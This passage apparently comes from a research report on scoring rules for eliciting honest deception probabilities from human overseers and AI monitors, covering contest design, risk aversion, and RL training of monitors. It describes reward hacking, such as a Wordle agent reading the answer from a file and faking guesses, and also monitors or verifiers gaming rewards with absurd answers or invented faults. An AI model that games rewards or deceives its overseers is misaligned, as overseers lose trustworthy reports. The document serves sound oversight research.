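Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest with a single winner must involve some chance if it is always to make honesty a judge's strictly best strategy. A judge can report infinitely many probabilities, but a contest without chance has only a few possible results, so many different reports must lead to the same result.

Their solution is to let scores determine the chance of winning:

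1. Every judge reports on every output before learning any answers.
2. The organiser scores each report with a strictly proper rule that stays between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score.
3. For each output, each of the n judges gets a chance of winning equal to 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n. These chances always add up to 1.
4. The organiser draws a winner for each output, and the judge with the most wins takes the prize.

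In the example with judges A and B, A estimates a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 49.9% chance by reporting 91%. If the judge with the higher score always wins, the same exaggeration raises A's chance from 20% to 80%.

A simpler version draws one output at random and gives the prize to the winner of that output's lottery. It makes honesty the best strategy even when outputs are related, but the result depends heavily on luck. With n judges, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect judge among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. The version with many lotteries picks the most accurate judge almost every time if there are enough outputs, but it requires the outputs to be independent. Neither version can use the log score, because its penalties have no limit.

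When deception is rare, a contest can need a very large number of outputs to identify the better judge reliably. If the diligent judge from the running example competes against one who always says 1%, its Brier score is better by only 0.0013 per output. Over 10,000 outputs, it can expect to win about 13 more lotteries than its rival, but the standard deviation of that difference is 100, so it has only about a 55% chance of winning the prize. Using the yes-or-no contract with a 5% threshold instead of the Brier score raises that chance to about 73%.

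Frongillo and colleagues found a more efficient method than event lotteries for picking a judge close to the best. With n judges, the number of outputs a contest needs grows in proportion to n log n under event lotteries, but only to log n under their method, the same rate as if every judge were honest from the start. Going from 100 judges to 10,000 multiplies the number of outputs by 200 under event lotteries but only doubles it under their method.

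One method for picking the winning judge comes from online learning, where an algorithm gradually shifts weight towards whichever adviser has done best. In one version, a judge's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of its total score times a small constant. Because the constant is small, the score on a single output changes that chance only slightly and almost linearly, so the judge does best by reporting something close to its belief. Honesty is therefore only approximately optimal, and the proof assumes that judges consider the outputs independent.

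Monroe and colleagues write that such methods are still rare in practice. A developer of Good Judgment Open's platform, replying to Sempere and Lawsen's forum post on these problems, wrote that they had tried prizes based on chance, which seemed "somewhat helpful".

### Shrinking probabilities in the deepfake contest

In Kaggle's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, entrants built detectors that gave each video a probability of being fake. Log loss, the log score written as a penalty, determined their rank. An entrant can limit the penalty for a confident mistake by clipping the reported probabilities or shrinking them all towards 50%.

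Shrinking probabilities toward 50% can be honest, even though it looks like hedging. Kaggle ranks entries on a hidden test set, which may contain kinds of fakes that were missing from the detector's training data. Suppose a detector always reports 1% or 99%, and was right 99% of the time on its developer's videos. If it is right only 85% of the time on the hidden videos, its average log loss is 0.70, slightly worse than if it reported 50% every time. If it reports 15% and 85% instead, its loss falls to 0.42.

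The developer doesn't know in advance how accurate their detector will be. If they consider 99% and 85% equally likely, they believe a video it labels fake has a 92% chance of being fake. Reporting 92% is therefore honest, even though the software's output was 99%. It would be hedging only if they believed 99% and reported 92% to protect a lead, though the submission would look the same in both cases.

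Shrinking probabilities toward 50% limits the loss when forecasts are bad but increases it when they are good. *So the time has come put your brackets on the table* (2015) tested this on 30 seasons of college basketball forecasts, using several settings, the strongest of which turned 90% into about 77%. The original probabilities had the lowest loss in two thirds of the seasons, but the strongest shrinking was best in 2011, when the model did worst.

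### Choosing a monitor from a leaderboard

Even if everyone in a contest is honest, the winner may be more lucky than skilled. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants who answered 100 questions. The best contestant always reported the true probability, while the worst was off by 30 percentage points, randomly up or down. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won. The best contestants made nearly identical forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' scores varied more, because some of them happened to err in the right direction on most questions.

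MacKay calculates that if every true probability is 50%, a forecaster who is always off by ten points beats a perfect one about 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400. In a field of hundreds, a few such forecasters will nearly always come out ahead by luck.

The paradox is weaker in less extreme conditions. When even the best contestants were off by 10 or 15 points, accuracy improved the chance of winning, though less than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but AI monitors tend to make the same mistakes, so luck may create smaller differences between their scores. The "superforecasters" chosen from earlier tournaments stayed accurate in later years, which suggests that a good result often reflects more than luck.

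A developer should therefore treat a leaderboard as a shortlist and test the top few monitors again on new outputs. The test has to be large if deception is rare. On a random sample of 500 outputs from the running example, a judge who always says 1% would beat the diligent judge on Brier score about one time in eight. Scoring the judges on their flags at the 5% threshold instead would cut this to about one time in twenty. With all 10,000 outputs, the diligent judge's Brier lead would average 12.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so that judge would almost never lose.

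A developer should recalculate the scores using its own weights for misses and false alarms. AUROC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are calibrated, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate.

All the monitors in a contest must judge the same outputs. Sempere and Lawsen showed that forecasters can otherwise improve their average Brier score by skipping uncertain questions, even when they know the exact probabilities. A monitor with an average loss of 0.0099, which is what always saying 1% would get if 1% of outputs were deceptive, could lower that average by skipping every output with between a 1% and a 99% chance of being deceptive, and those include nearly all the outputs that most need a judge.

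If monitors are scored against other entrants, a company can raise its monitor's score by entering several bad ones under other names. Scoring against a fixed baseline prevents this, but a company can still enter 20 versions of one monitor and advertise the luckiest, so the developer should ask how many versions each company tried.

Monroe and colleagues suggest limiting what a leaderboard reveals during a contest, since competitors who know they are far ahead or behind have the most reason to distort their reports. Before using the chosen monitor, the developer should check its probabilities against audited outputs from real use. A monitor that won by exaggerating may still rank outputs well, but its probabilities may be too low for the developer's cutoff. For example, if a tenth of the outputs it rates at 2% are deceptive, a developer who flags only outputs rated above 5% will miss them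 until they recalibrate the monitor.

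## How human overseers respond to scoring rules

Proper scoring rules reward honest reports from judges who maximise their average score. Many people would accept a lower average score for a more predictable bonus, and few will work through a formula before each report. Economists usually study both problems with coloured balls drawn from urns, because the experimenter then knows the right probability.

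### Risk aversion under the Brier score

Suppose an overseer's bonus for each output is the Brier score in dollars, 1 − (y − p)². Reporting a 50% chance of deception pays 75 cents whether the output is honest or deceptive. Reporting 2% pays almost the full dollar if the output is honest, but only 4 cents if it is deceptive. An overseer who dislikes that risk can reduce it by reporting more than 2%.

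Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function u whose slope, u′, falls as the amount of money rises, so an extra cent matters more to someone who has less. A person with belief q who maximises expected utility chooses the report p for which

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × u′(1 − (1 − p)²) / u′(1 − p²).

If p is below 50%, the overseer earns less when the output is deceptive than when it isn't. An extra cent is worth more to the overseer when they earn less, so the last fraction is above 1 and the report is higher than the belief. Above 50% the effect reverses, so reports on both sides move towards 50%.

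If an overseer's utility is the square root of the bonus, they will report about 35% when they believe the probability of deception is 30%, and about 5.7% when they believe it is 2%. The second report is above the decision threshold of 5%. This overseer would trigger a check on every output they thought more than about 1.6% likely to be deceptive, so risk aversion leads to over-flagging when deception is rare. The example is extreme because it treats the bonus for one output as the overseer's entire wealth. With a belief of 2%, someone who thought of the same dollar as an addition to $1,000 in savings would report almost exactly 2%.

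*Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2016) explains that as people become more risk-averse, their reports move towards the safe report, which pays the same whatever happens. Under the Brier score the safe report is 50%, but a developer can change it. Adding 90 cents to the bonus whenever the output turns out to be deceptive makes 5% the safe report, paying 99.75 cents either way, without changing which report has the highest average payment. A cautious overseer then moves every report towards 5% without crossing it, so people still check the right outputs, but the reported probabilities would remain too close together.

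### Paying in chances of a prize

Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, credits Savage with two remedies for risk aversion: keep the payments small, or pay in chances of winning something. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turned the second idea into a general method. For a report on deception, it works like this:

1. The overseer reports p.
2. An auditor establishes whether the output was deceptive.
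3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The overseer wins a fixed prize if the squared error (y − p)² is below that number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing.

The chance of winning is 1 − (y − p)², which is the Brier score. Let A be the prize and B the smaller amount. The overseer's expected utility is then

u(B) + [u(A) − u(B)] × chance of winning.

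Since the overseer can only end up with A or B, the shape of their utility function between the two doesn't matter. Anyone who prefers A to B does best by reporting honestly, because that maximises the chance of getting A. The overseer who puts the probability at 2% has a 98.0% chance of getting A with an honest report and a 97.9% chance with a report of 5.7%.

An early version of the paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), describes a test with 153 students at Hokkaido University. They knew the contents of an urn and reported the chance that a ball drawn from it would have a certain colour, once under the binarized rule and once under ordinary Brier payments. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 10.3 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13.0 under Brier payments. More risk-averse students gave reports closer to 50% under Brier payments, but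 risk aversion had no detectable effect under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found that these results also held when separate groups faced the two rules.

The method doesn't help with overseers who gain or lose from the deception itself. Hossain and Okui point out that no scoring rule can reveal such a person's belief unless the designer also knows their utility function.

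Explaining squared errors to an overseer takes time, but Wilson and Vespa's *Paired-Uniform Scoring* gives an equivalent procedure that needs no formula. The computer draws two numbers between 0 and 100. If the output was deceptive, the overseer wins when the report is higher than at least one of them. If it was honest, the overseer wins when the report is lower than at least one. Two ten-sided dice can replace the computer if the overseer chooses among ranges instead of exact numbers. The lowest range is then 0 to 5%, which happens to end at the decision threshold in the running example.

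### False reports in Pittsburgh

By the early 2020s, many economists preferred the binarized rule for paying people to report their beliefs. But in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that people who understood the rule's payments reported less honestly.

Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 3 in 10. They then had to report that chance, so they already knew the right answer. They did this in ten rounds, with a prize of $8, and later reported again after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. Every group of about 60 students heard that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but the groups differed in what else they learned about the payments.

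The table covers rounds in which the stated chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%. A false report is any number other than the stated chance. The last two columns leave out the few false reports that were on the opposite side of 50% from the stated chance.

| What participants learned | False reports | Towards 50% | Towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
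| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| How the draw worked, without figures | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No details | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Results after each round: rounds 1 and 2 | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Results after each round: rounds 9 and 10 | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

When the stated chance was exactly 50%, about a quarter of reports were false with or without the figures. The figures therefore increased false reports only when the stated chance was above or below 50%, where people could shift their reports towards the middle.

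A participant who knows that red has an 80% chance, and says so, wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these figures to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue. It is still tempting, because the participant gives up 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. One participant explained that a 50–50 report paid out 75% of the time "regardless of which urn was selected".

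The false reports look like risk aversion, but participants' attitudes to risk in other gambles did not predict them. Danz and colleagues estimate that 38% of the false reports came from the task itself, such as confusion about the question. Roughly another 25% came from trouble combining the two chances of winning, since the calculator removed that many. The remaining 37% were related to the incentives in some other way.

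Another experiment removed the question about beliefs and asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of winning chances, given a 20% or 30% chance that red would count. At 20%, half of them chose a pair closer to the middle than the best one, and at most 30% chose the best. In a separate online test, ordinary Brier payments did no better than the binarized rule, and showing people the full figures raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

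The error rate rose in the group that learned its results after each round, and most of the additional false reports went towards the nearer extreme. Danz and colleagues count the rise as further evidence of a pull to the centre, but these results are stronger evidence that knowing the payments increases errors than that it makes people hedge.

The pull to the centre also affected beliefs that people had formed themselves. In a repeat of a well-known study of competition, participants reported how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. When participants saw no payment figures, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who performed equally well. When they saw the figures, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 4 points, mainly because men's reports moved towards the middle.

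Overseers are most tempted to misreport when deception is unlikely. Someone who believes 1% but reports 11% raises their chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the output is deceptive, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if it is honest. Their overall chance of winning falls by just one percentage point, but the report now triggers a check. The lowest chance stated to participants in the experiment was 20%, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would do this at 1%, but the bias was stronger at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%.

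### Later tests and simpler instructions

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. New experiments have given mixed results.

Healy and the economist John Kagel looked for deliberate misreporting by having pairs of students at Ohio State University use a chat window to agree on one report for each question. Of roughly 60 pairs under the binarized rule, 11 discussed using the payment figures to look for better odds, but only two reported something other than what they had said they believed. On a question about 20 marbles, 12 of them red, 96.6% of people working alone answered correctly under the binarized rule, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no payment details. On a coin toss, those who saw no payment details did better, with 93.7% correct compared with 84.8%. A later online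 version, with about 100 people per group, also failed to reproduce the Pittsburgh result.

Healy suspects that the slider participants in Pittsburgh used to enter their reports contributed to the errors, since it encourages inexact answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group without payment details used the same slider and made far fewer errors. The correct answers also differed between the experiments. The marble and coin questions had answers of 60% and 50%, which leave little or no room for hedging towards the middle. The chats would reveal a deliberate plan to misreport, but not a vague feeling that a moderate number is safer.

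People don't always exploit a flawed scoring rule. Healy reports that in preliminary tests of the linear score, which rewards exaggeration, only one of more than 30 participants mentioned the opportunity to gain by exaggerating, and their partner dismissed it. Bessler's forecasters learned to exploit such a rule only over many rounds, so an overseer who does the job every day may have more time to find the flaw than a student in a one-hour session.

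*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared paid and unpaid reports. People under the binarized rule took longer and made larger errors than people who stated their beliefs with no reward for accuracy. Better probability skills did not reduce those errors. In this test, the right answer was again available to anyone who paid attention. Unpaid overseers might do worse on long agent records, where finding the answer takes work that pay can encourage.

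Overseers can learn how a scoring rule works without seeing full figures. The Pittsburgh group that learned how the draw worked but saw no winning chances gave false reports in 24.5% of all rounds, compared with 21.7% for the group without details and 41.5% for the group with full figures. Healy prefers a similar arrangement that explains the mechanism in the instructions but leaves it off the decision screen. In the online test, 95% of people who saw the binarized rule this way passed a comprehension test, compared with 86% of those who could also see the details as they answered.

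A developer could follow this pattern by truthfully telling overseers that honest reports give them the best chance of a bonus, describing the two random numbers, and giving the full formula to anyone who asks. Reporting bonuses as a monthly total would also give overseers less to react to than a result for every output. In Pittsburgh, the group that saw its chances of winning after every round reached the error rate of the fully informed group within four rounds.

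Another option is to change the question. Healy favours a list of 100 choices, each between a prize if the event happens and a fixed chance of the same prize, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The person's reported probability determines the row where they switch from the first option to the second, and the computer pays out one row at random. A false report can only give the person an option they like less on some rows, so they needn't average anything. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a belief is above a cutoff when that is all anyone needs to know, as under the yes-or-no contract for flags.

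### Several payments at once

Overseers can also hedge one payment with another. Suppose an overseer receives a Brier payment for each report and a team bonus if no deception is discovered that month. Overstating the probability of deception then raises the overseer's Brier payment in the months when the team loses its bonus.

In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether people hedge when they both play a game and forecast what other players will do. They compared paying for both tasks with paying for only one, chosen at random afterwards, which removes the opportunity to hedge because people never receive both payments. According to Healy's slides, the answer to whether people hedged was "no" in that study's main game and "very little" in experiments by Armantier and Treich (2013). Blanco and colleagues did find that many people hedged when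 the opportunity was obvious and the gain was large, as might be the case with a widely discussed team bonus.

Averaging a bonus over many outputs makes it less risky. An overseer who believes and reports 30% on a single output earns 51 or 91 cents, with a standard deviation of 18 cents. If the bonus is the average over 500 independent outputs like this one, the standard deviation falls below one cent, and even a cautious overseer has little reason to hedge. Averaging doesn't remove the risk if the outputs share a cause, such as one model's habit of hiding failed steps. Paying for one randomly chosen output keeps the reports separate but restores the full risk of a single payment, and the binarized rule is most useful in that case.

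### Rare targets and rewards

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. An overseer with that 30% miss rate would miss 30 of the 100 deceptive outputs in the running example.

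Part of this shift makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, since an uncertain shape is less likely to be a tool when tools are rare. If so, changing the rewards for each kind of answer should change the behaviour. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) confirmed this in *Homo Economicus in Visual Search*. They varied how often a target appeared and the rewards and penalties for finding or missing it. People missed more targets when targets were rarer, but higher rewards for detection offset this effect. A model that assumed people maximise their reward predicted the detection rates well.

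This is encouraging for the yes-or-no contract, which pays 19 times as much for a correct flag as it deducts for a false one. But higher rewards can improve detection by making people more willing to say yes, which also causes more false alarms. They don't make a hidden object easier to see. Planted cases address the rarity itself by giving overseers more to find.

### When people can't tell

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents on lie detection, with more than 24,000 judges. On average, people without special aids classified 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

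An overseer with those rates would catch 47 of the 100 deceptive outputs and flag 3,861 honest ones, for a total loss of 4,868. Flagging nothing would lose only 1,900. A flag from this overseer raises the probability of deception from 1% to 1.2%. Reaching the 5% threshold would require flags to be about 5.2 times as common on deceptive outputs as on honest ones, but they are only 1.2 times as common. This overseer would learn from a well-designed score to flag nothing, but not how to recognise lies.

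Most of those judges had little evidence beyond a stranger's words and manner, whereas someone checking an AI agent can compare its report with the record of what it did. But more evidence doesn't guarantee success. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full records and AI help reached an AUROC of 0.59, which was not significantly better than chance.

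In a 2023 experiment on AI oversight, Michael and colleagues graded debate judges with a log score and deducted 0.05 points for each extra round. A judge who was 80% sure would benefit from another round only if it seemed likely to move that belief by a little more than ten percentage points, up or down. A judge who said 99% on questions where 90% was right lost an average of about 0.21 points per question compared with saying 90%, roughly the deduction for four extra rounds. The judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong side. Both formats used the same kind of score, so the difference reflects the debate format and is little evidence of the score's effect.

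*Human-AI Complementarity* varied raters' pay, but its accuracy bonus made no clear difference. A rater with 68% accuracy who completed exactly six ratings had about a 38% chance of reaching the 80% accuracy required for the bonus, and raising accuracy to 75% would have increased that chance to 53%. Raters therefore had a good reason to improve, which suggests they lacked skill or information more than motivation. The bonus depended only on whether their verdicts were right, so it gave them no reason to report their confidence honestly.

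## Training AI monitors with scoring rules

An AI monitor doesn't need its scoring rule explained during training, because the score changes the model directly. This avoids the confusion seen in Pittsburgh, but it also means that a flaw in the formula, or in the algorithm that applies it, affects the monitor even if the model never reasons about its reward.

### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. For a monitor that reports probabilities, one round works like this:

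1. The monitor reads an agent's record several times. Each time, it writes out some reasoning and then a probability p that the output is deceptive.
2. The developer looks up the label y and scores each attempt, for example with the Brier score 1 − (y − p)².
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The adjustment covers every word of an attempt, including the reasoning.

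Where no labels exist, other models' answers can take their place, as in Qiu and colleagues' training experiment.

Training doesn't require giving the monitor the right probability. Suppose 10% of a certain kind of output is deceptive, the monitor can't tell which outputs those are, and it reports probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% in four attempts.

| Report | Advantage if honest | Advantage if deceptive | Average over many outputs |
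|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.025 | −0.170 | +0.006 |
| 5% | +0.023 | −0.112 | +0.010 |
| 10% | +0.016 | −0.019 | +0.012 |
| 30% | −0.064 | +0.301 | −0.028 |

The lowest report scores best on each honest output, and the highest scores best on each deceptive one. Over many outputs, the 10% report scores best. Subtracting the group's average score doesn't change this, because it shifts the scores of all attempts on the same output equally.

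The monitor learns probabilities that are right for its training data, which often contain far more deception than real use. If half the training outputs are deceptive, a monitor that can't tell deceptive outputs from honest ones learns to report 50%. To use its reports where only 1% of outputs are deceptive, the developer must divide the reported odds by 99, the same kind of correction as for planted cases. The 5% decision threshold then corresponds to an uncorrected report of about 84%.

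### Rewarding a model for knowing when it is right

Most experiments with such rewards have trained models to judge their own answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started from the usual reward for reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward gives a model no reason to admit that it is guessing. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the model's stated confidence. Their reward is

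c − (p − c)².

If an answer has probability r of being correct and the model reports a confidence of p = r, the average reward is r − r(1 − r) = r². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its real confidence in it.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the squared-error term. With the squared error alone, a model that gives its best answer, which has a 70% chance of being correct, and reports 70% confidence earns −0.21 on average. If it instead gives an absurd answer and reports 0% confidence, it earns 0, the highest possible reward. Adding the correctness term raises the average reward for the best answer to 0.49, while the absurd answer still earns 0.

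Adding the correctness term to a log score doesn't solve the problem. The average reward for an honest report is then r + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is negative for any r between 0 and about 65%, so the absurd answer gets a higher reward whenever the model's confidence is in that range. Damani and colleagues show that the combination works with any proper rule whose rewards are bounded, if correctness has enough weight.

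*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score safely by separating answering from stating confidence. The model first writes an answer, then states its confidence in it from 0 to 10. Only the second step is rewarded, using the clipped log score of that confidence. Because the reward never affects how the model answers, the model can't learn to raise its score by choosing a bad answer.

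A monitor that judges another model's output is in a similar position. The output is deceptive or honest before the monitor reads it, so the monitor can't swap a hard case for an easy one. The loophole returns if the monitor chooses which claim to rate. If it is asked to name a suspected lie and give its confidence, it could name something absurd and report 0%. The developer should therefore ask for the probability that the whole output is deceptive.

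Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be uncertain. The table compares the results, and its last column gives the calibration error on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Brier loss | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error elsewhere |
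|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term barely reduced accuracy and removed most of the overconfidence. But a model that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have had a Brier loss of about 0.24, so the trained model was only slightly better than that at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

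The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. When the team told the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the Brier term to skip that analysis, its error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

The separate classifier in the table is the closest to a monitor because it is a second model trained to judge the first one's answers. On mathematics, it had the same calibration error as the model trained with the combined reward (0.10) and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). So a model isn't always the best judge of its own work, although the classifier's calibration was worse on unfamiliar questions in both experiments.

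Damani and colleagues also improved accuracy by using stated confidence to choose among several answers to a question. Training a model to be chosen this way would reward it for inflating its confidence, as agents competing for selection did.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Before training, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. Estimating confidence from how often repeated answers agreed, which requires no training, gave a calibration error of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82. The team reports that training with its reward substantially improved calibration, including on medical and common-sense questions that it hadn't used in training.

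A scale from 0 to 10 would be too coarse for rare deception, because a monitor could report 0% or 10% but nothing in between. Under a log score clipped at 0.001, reporting 10% would give a better expected score than reporting 0% once the monitor's belief exceeded about 2.2%, so it would report 10% for both a 3% case and a 9% case.

### How the training algorithm can undo the scoring rule

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, subtracts the group's average score from each score to get an advantage, then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the earlier example, the four scores have a standard deviation of 0.037 if the output is honest and 0.182 if it is deceptive. Dividing by these numbers reduces the weight of a deceptive output, relative to an honest one, to about a fifth of what it should be.

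| Report | Average advantage | Average advantage after division |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.006 | +0.52 |
| 5% | +0.010 | +0.50 |
| 10% | +0.012 | +0.37 |
| 30% | −0.028 | −1.39 |

The monitor now gains most by reporting 2%, although 10% of these outputs are deceptive.

The distortion grows as the monitor's attempts become more alike. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, raising a report slightly above p gains (1 − p) units of score if the output is deceptive and loses p units if it is honest, up to a common factor. If q is the probability that the output is deceptive, the average gain is proportional to q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p, which is zero when p = q. When all attempts are close to p, the standard deviations of the scores in the two cases are also proportional to 1 − p and p. Dividing by them cancels these factors and leaves q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, the slope of the linear score, which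 rewards exaggeration. The monitor's reports therefore move towards 0 when q is below 50% and towards 1 when it is above, whichever proper rule the developer chose.

With two attempts per output, division leaves only the sign of the difference between the two scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The lower report scores higher whenever the output is honest, so it scores higher most of the time if q is below 50%. In that paper's experiments, which rewarded varied answers instead of accurate probabilities, division shifted the final mix of answers by up to 0.19.

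In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a minimal model that could report any whole percentage from 1 to 99. They used a log score and 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own fixed probability of a yes. Under GRPO, the model learned to report 1% for every category where that probability was below 50% and 99% for every category where it was above.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene in real biology experiments would strongly affect a cell. PPO and RLOO, two other training algorithms, subtract a baseline from each score but don't divide by the standard deviation.

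| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Leaving out the division fixed the problem. Accuracy was 75% for all four algorithms on the artificial data and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

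When deception is rare, the error could make a monitor useless. If the monitor learned to report 1% even for the outputs that the diligent judge flags, it would never cross the 5% threshold and would do no better than a judge who flags nothing.

### Training on some lies and meeting others

Even with a proper rule and a sound algorithm, training rewards correct probabilities only on the training data. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens on unfamiliar data. Its benchmark combines eleven public datasets on reward hacking, where a model satisfies a test without doing the intended task. For example, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the answer from a file, then makes up plausible guesses to hide that it cheated.

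The team trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. Training raised the probability of the correct answer, YES or NO, which amounts to maximising a log score. On the held-out datasets, average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895 and calibration error fell from 0.213 to 0.192. But the average Brier loss rose from 0.180 to 0.190, and the log loss from 0.550 to 1.373. Always assigning a probability of 50% would have given a log loss of 0.693. The trained monitor ranked outputs better but was sometimes very confident in wrong answers, which AUROC doesn't measure.

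On one dataset, School of Reward Hacks, even the ranking got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.869 to 0.729. Quan and colleagues therefore trained the monitor on the other five datasets with reinforcement learning, using the Brier score as the reward and not dividing by the standard deviation. The monitor judged each output eight times, each time writing its reasoning and then a whole number from 0 to 100. This avoided the earlier drop, and AUROC on School of Reward Hacks was 0.018 higher than the untrained model's. The gain was not statistically significant and came from a single training run, so it is weak evidence that a Brier reward produces a better monitor.

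A more basic problem was that the monitor often ran out of space before giving a number. It produced a usable probability for 61% of the outputs before training and 67.5% afterwards. The evaluation treated the rest as reports of 50%. If a developer did the same in the running example, and a third of the honest outputs lacked a number, people would check more than 3,200 honest outputs unnecessarily. The training algorithm ignored attempts without a number, so it didn't directly discourage them. By contrast, Bani-Harouni and colleagues gave such attempts a reward of −3, when the worst normal reward was −1.

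More training data doesn't necessarily help with unfamiliar cases. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 22 models on 3,010 examples that paired misbehaviour with harmless behaviour. They also trained a small Qwen model on 153,581 examples of misbehaviour that were relatively easy to construct, to see whether it would get better at spotting subtler kinds. They found that the gains were mostly limited to cases like those in the training data.

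### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

A monitor can reach the right verdict for a reason it made up. If the reward depends only on the verdict, training reinforces the invented reason too. A reviewer who investigates that reason then wastes time or dismisses a correct flag.

OpenAI had this problem in 2024 with critic models that it trained to find bugs in code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone.

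In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) added a second check to the reward for a verifier, which reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and gives it a grade s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, a verifier that followed the required format received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is a human expert's grade. This linear score rewards choosing a single best grade instead of stating doubt honestly. A verifier could also earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving it the right grade but listing faults that weren't there.

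To close the loophole, the team took these steps:

1. Experts graded the verifier's written analyses, checking whether the faults were real and justified the grade.
2. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades.
3. It multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the right verdict with worthless reasons now earned nothing.

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier's scores were also part of the reward, so some of the gain may reflect its biases rather than better analyses.

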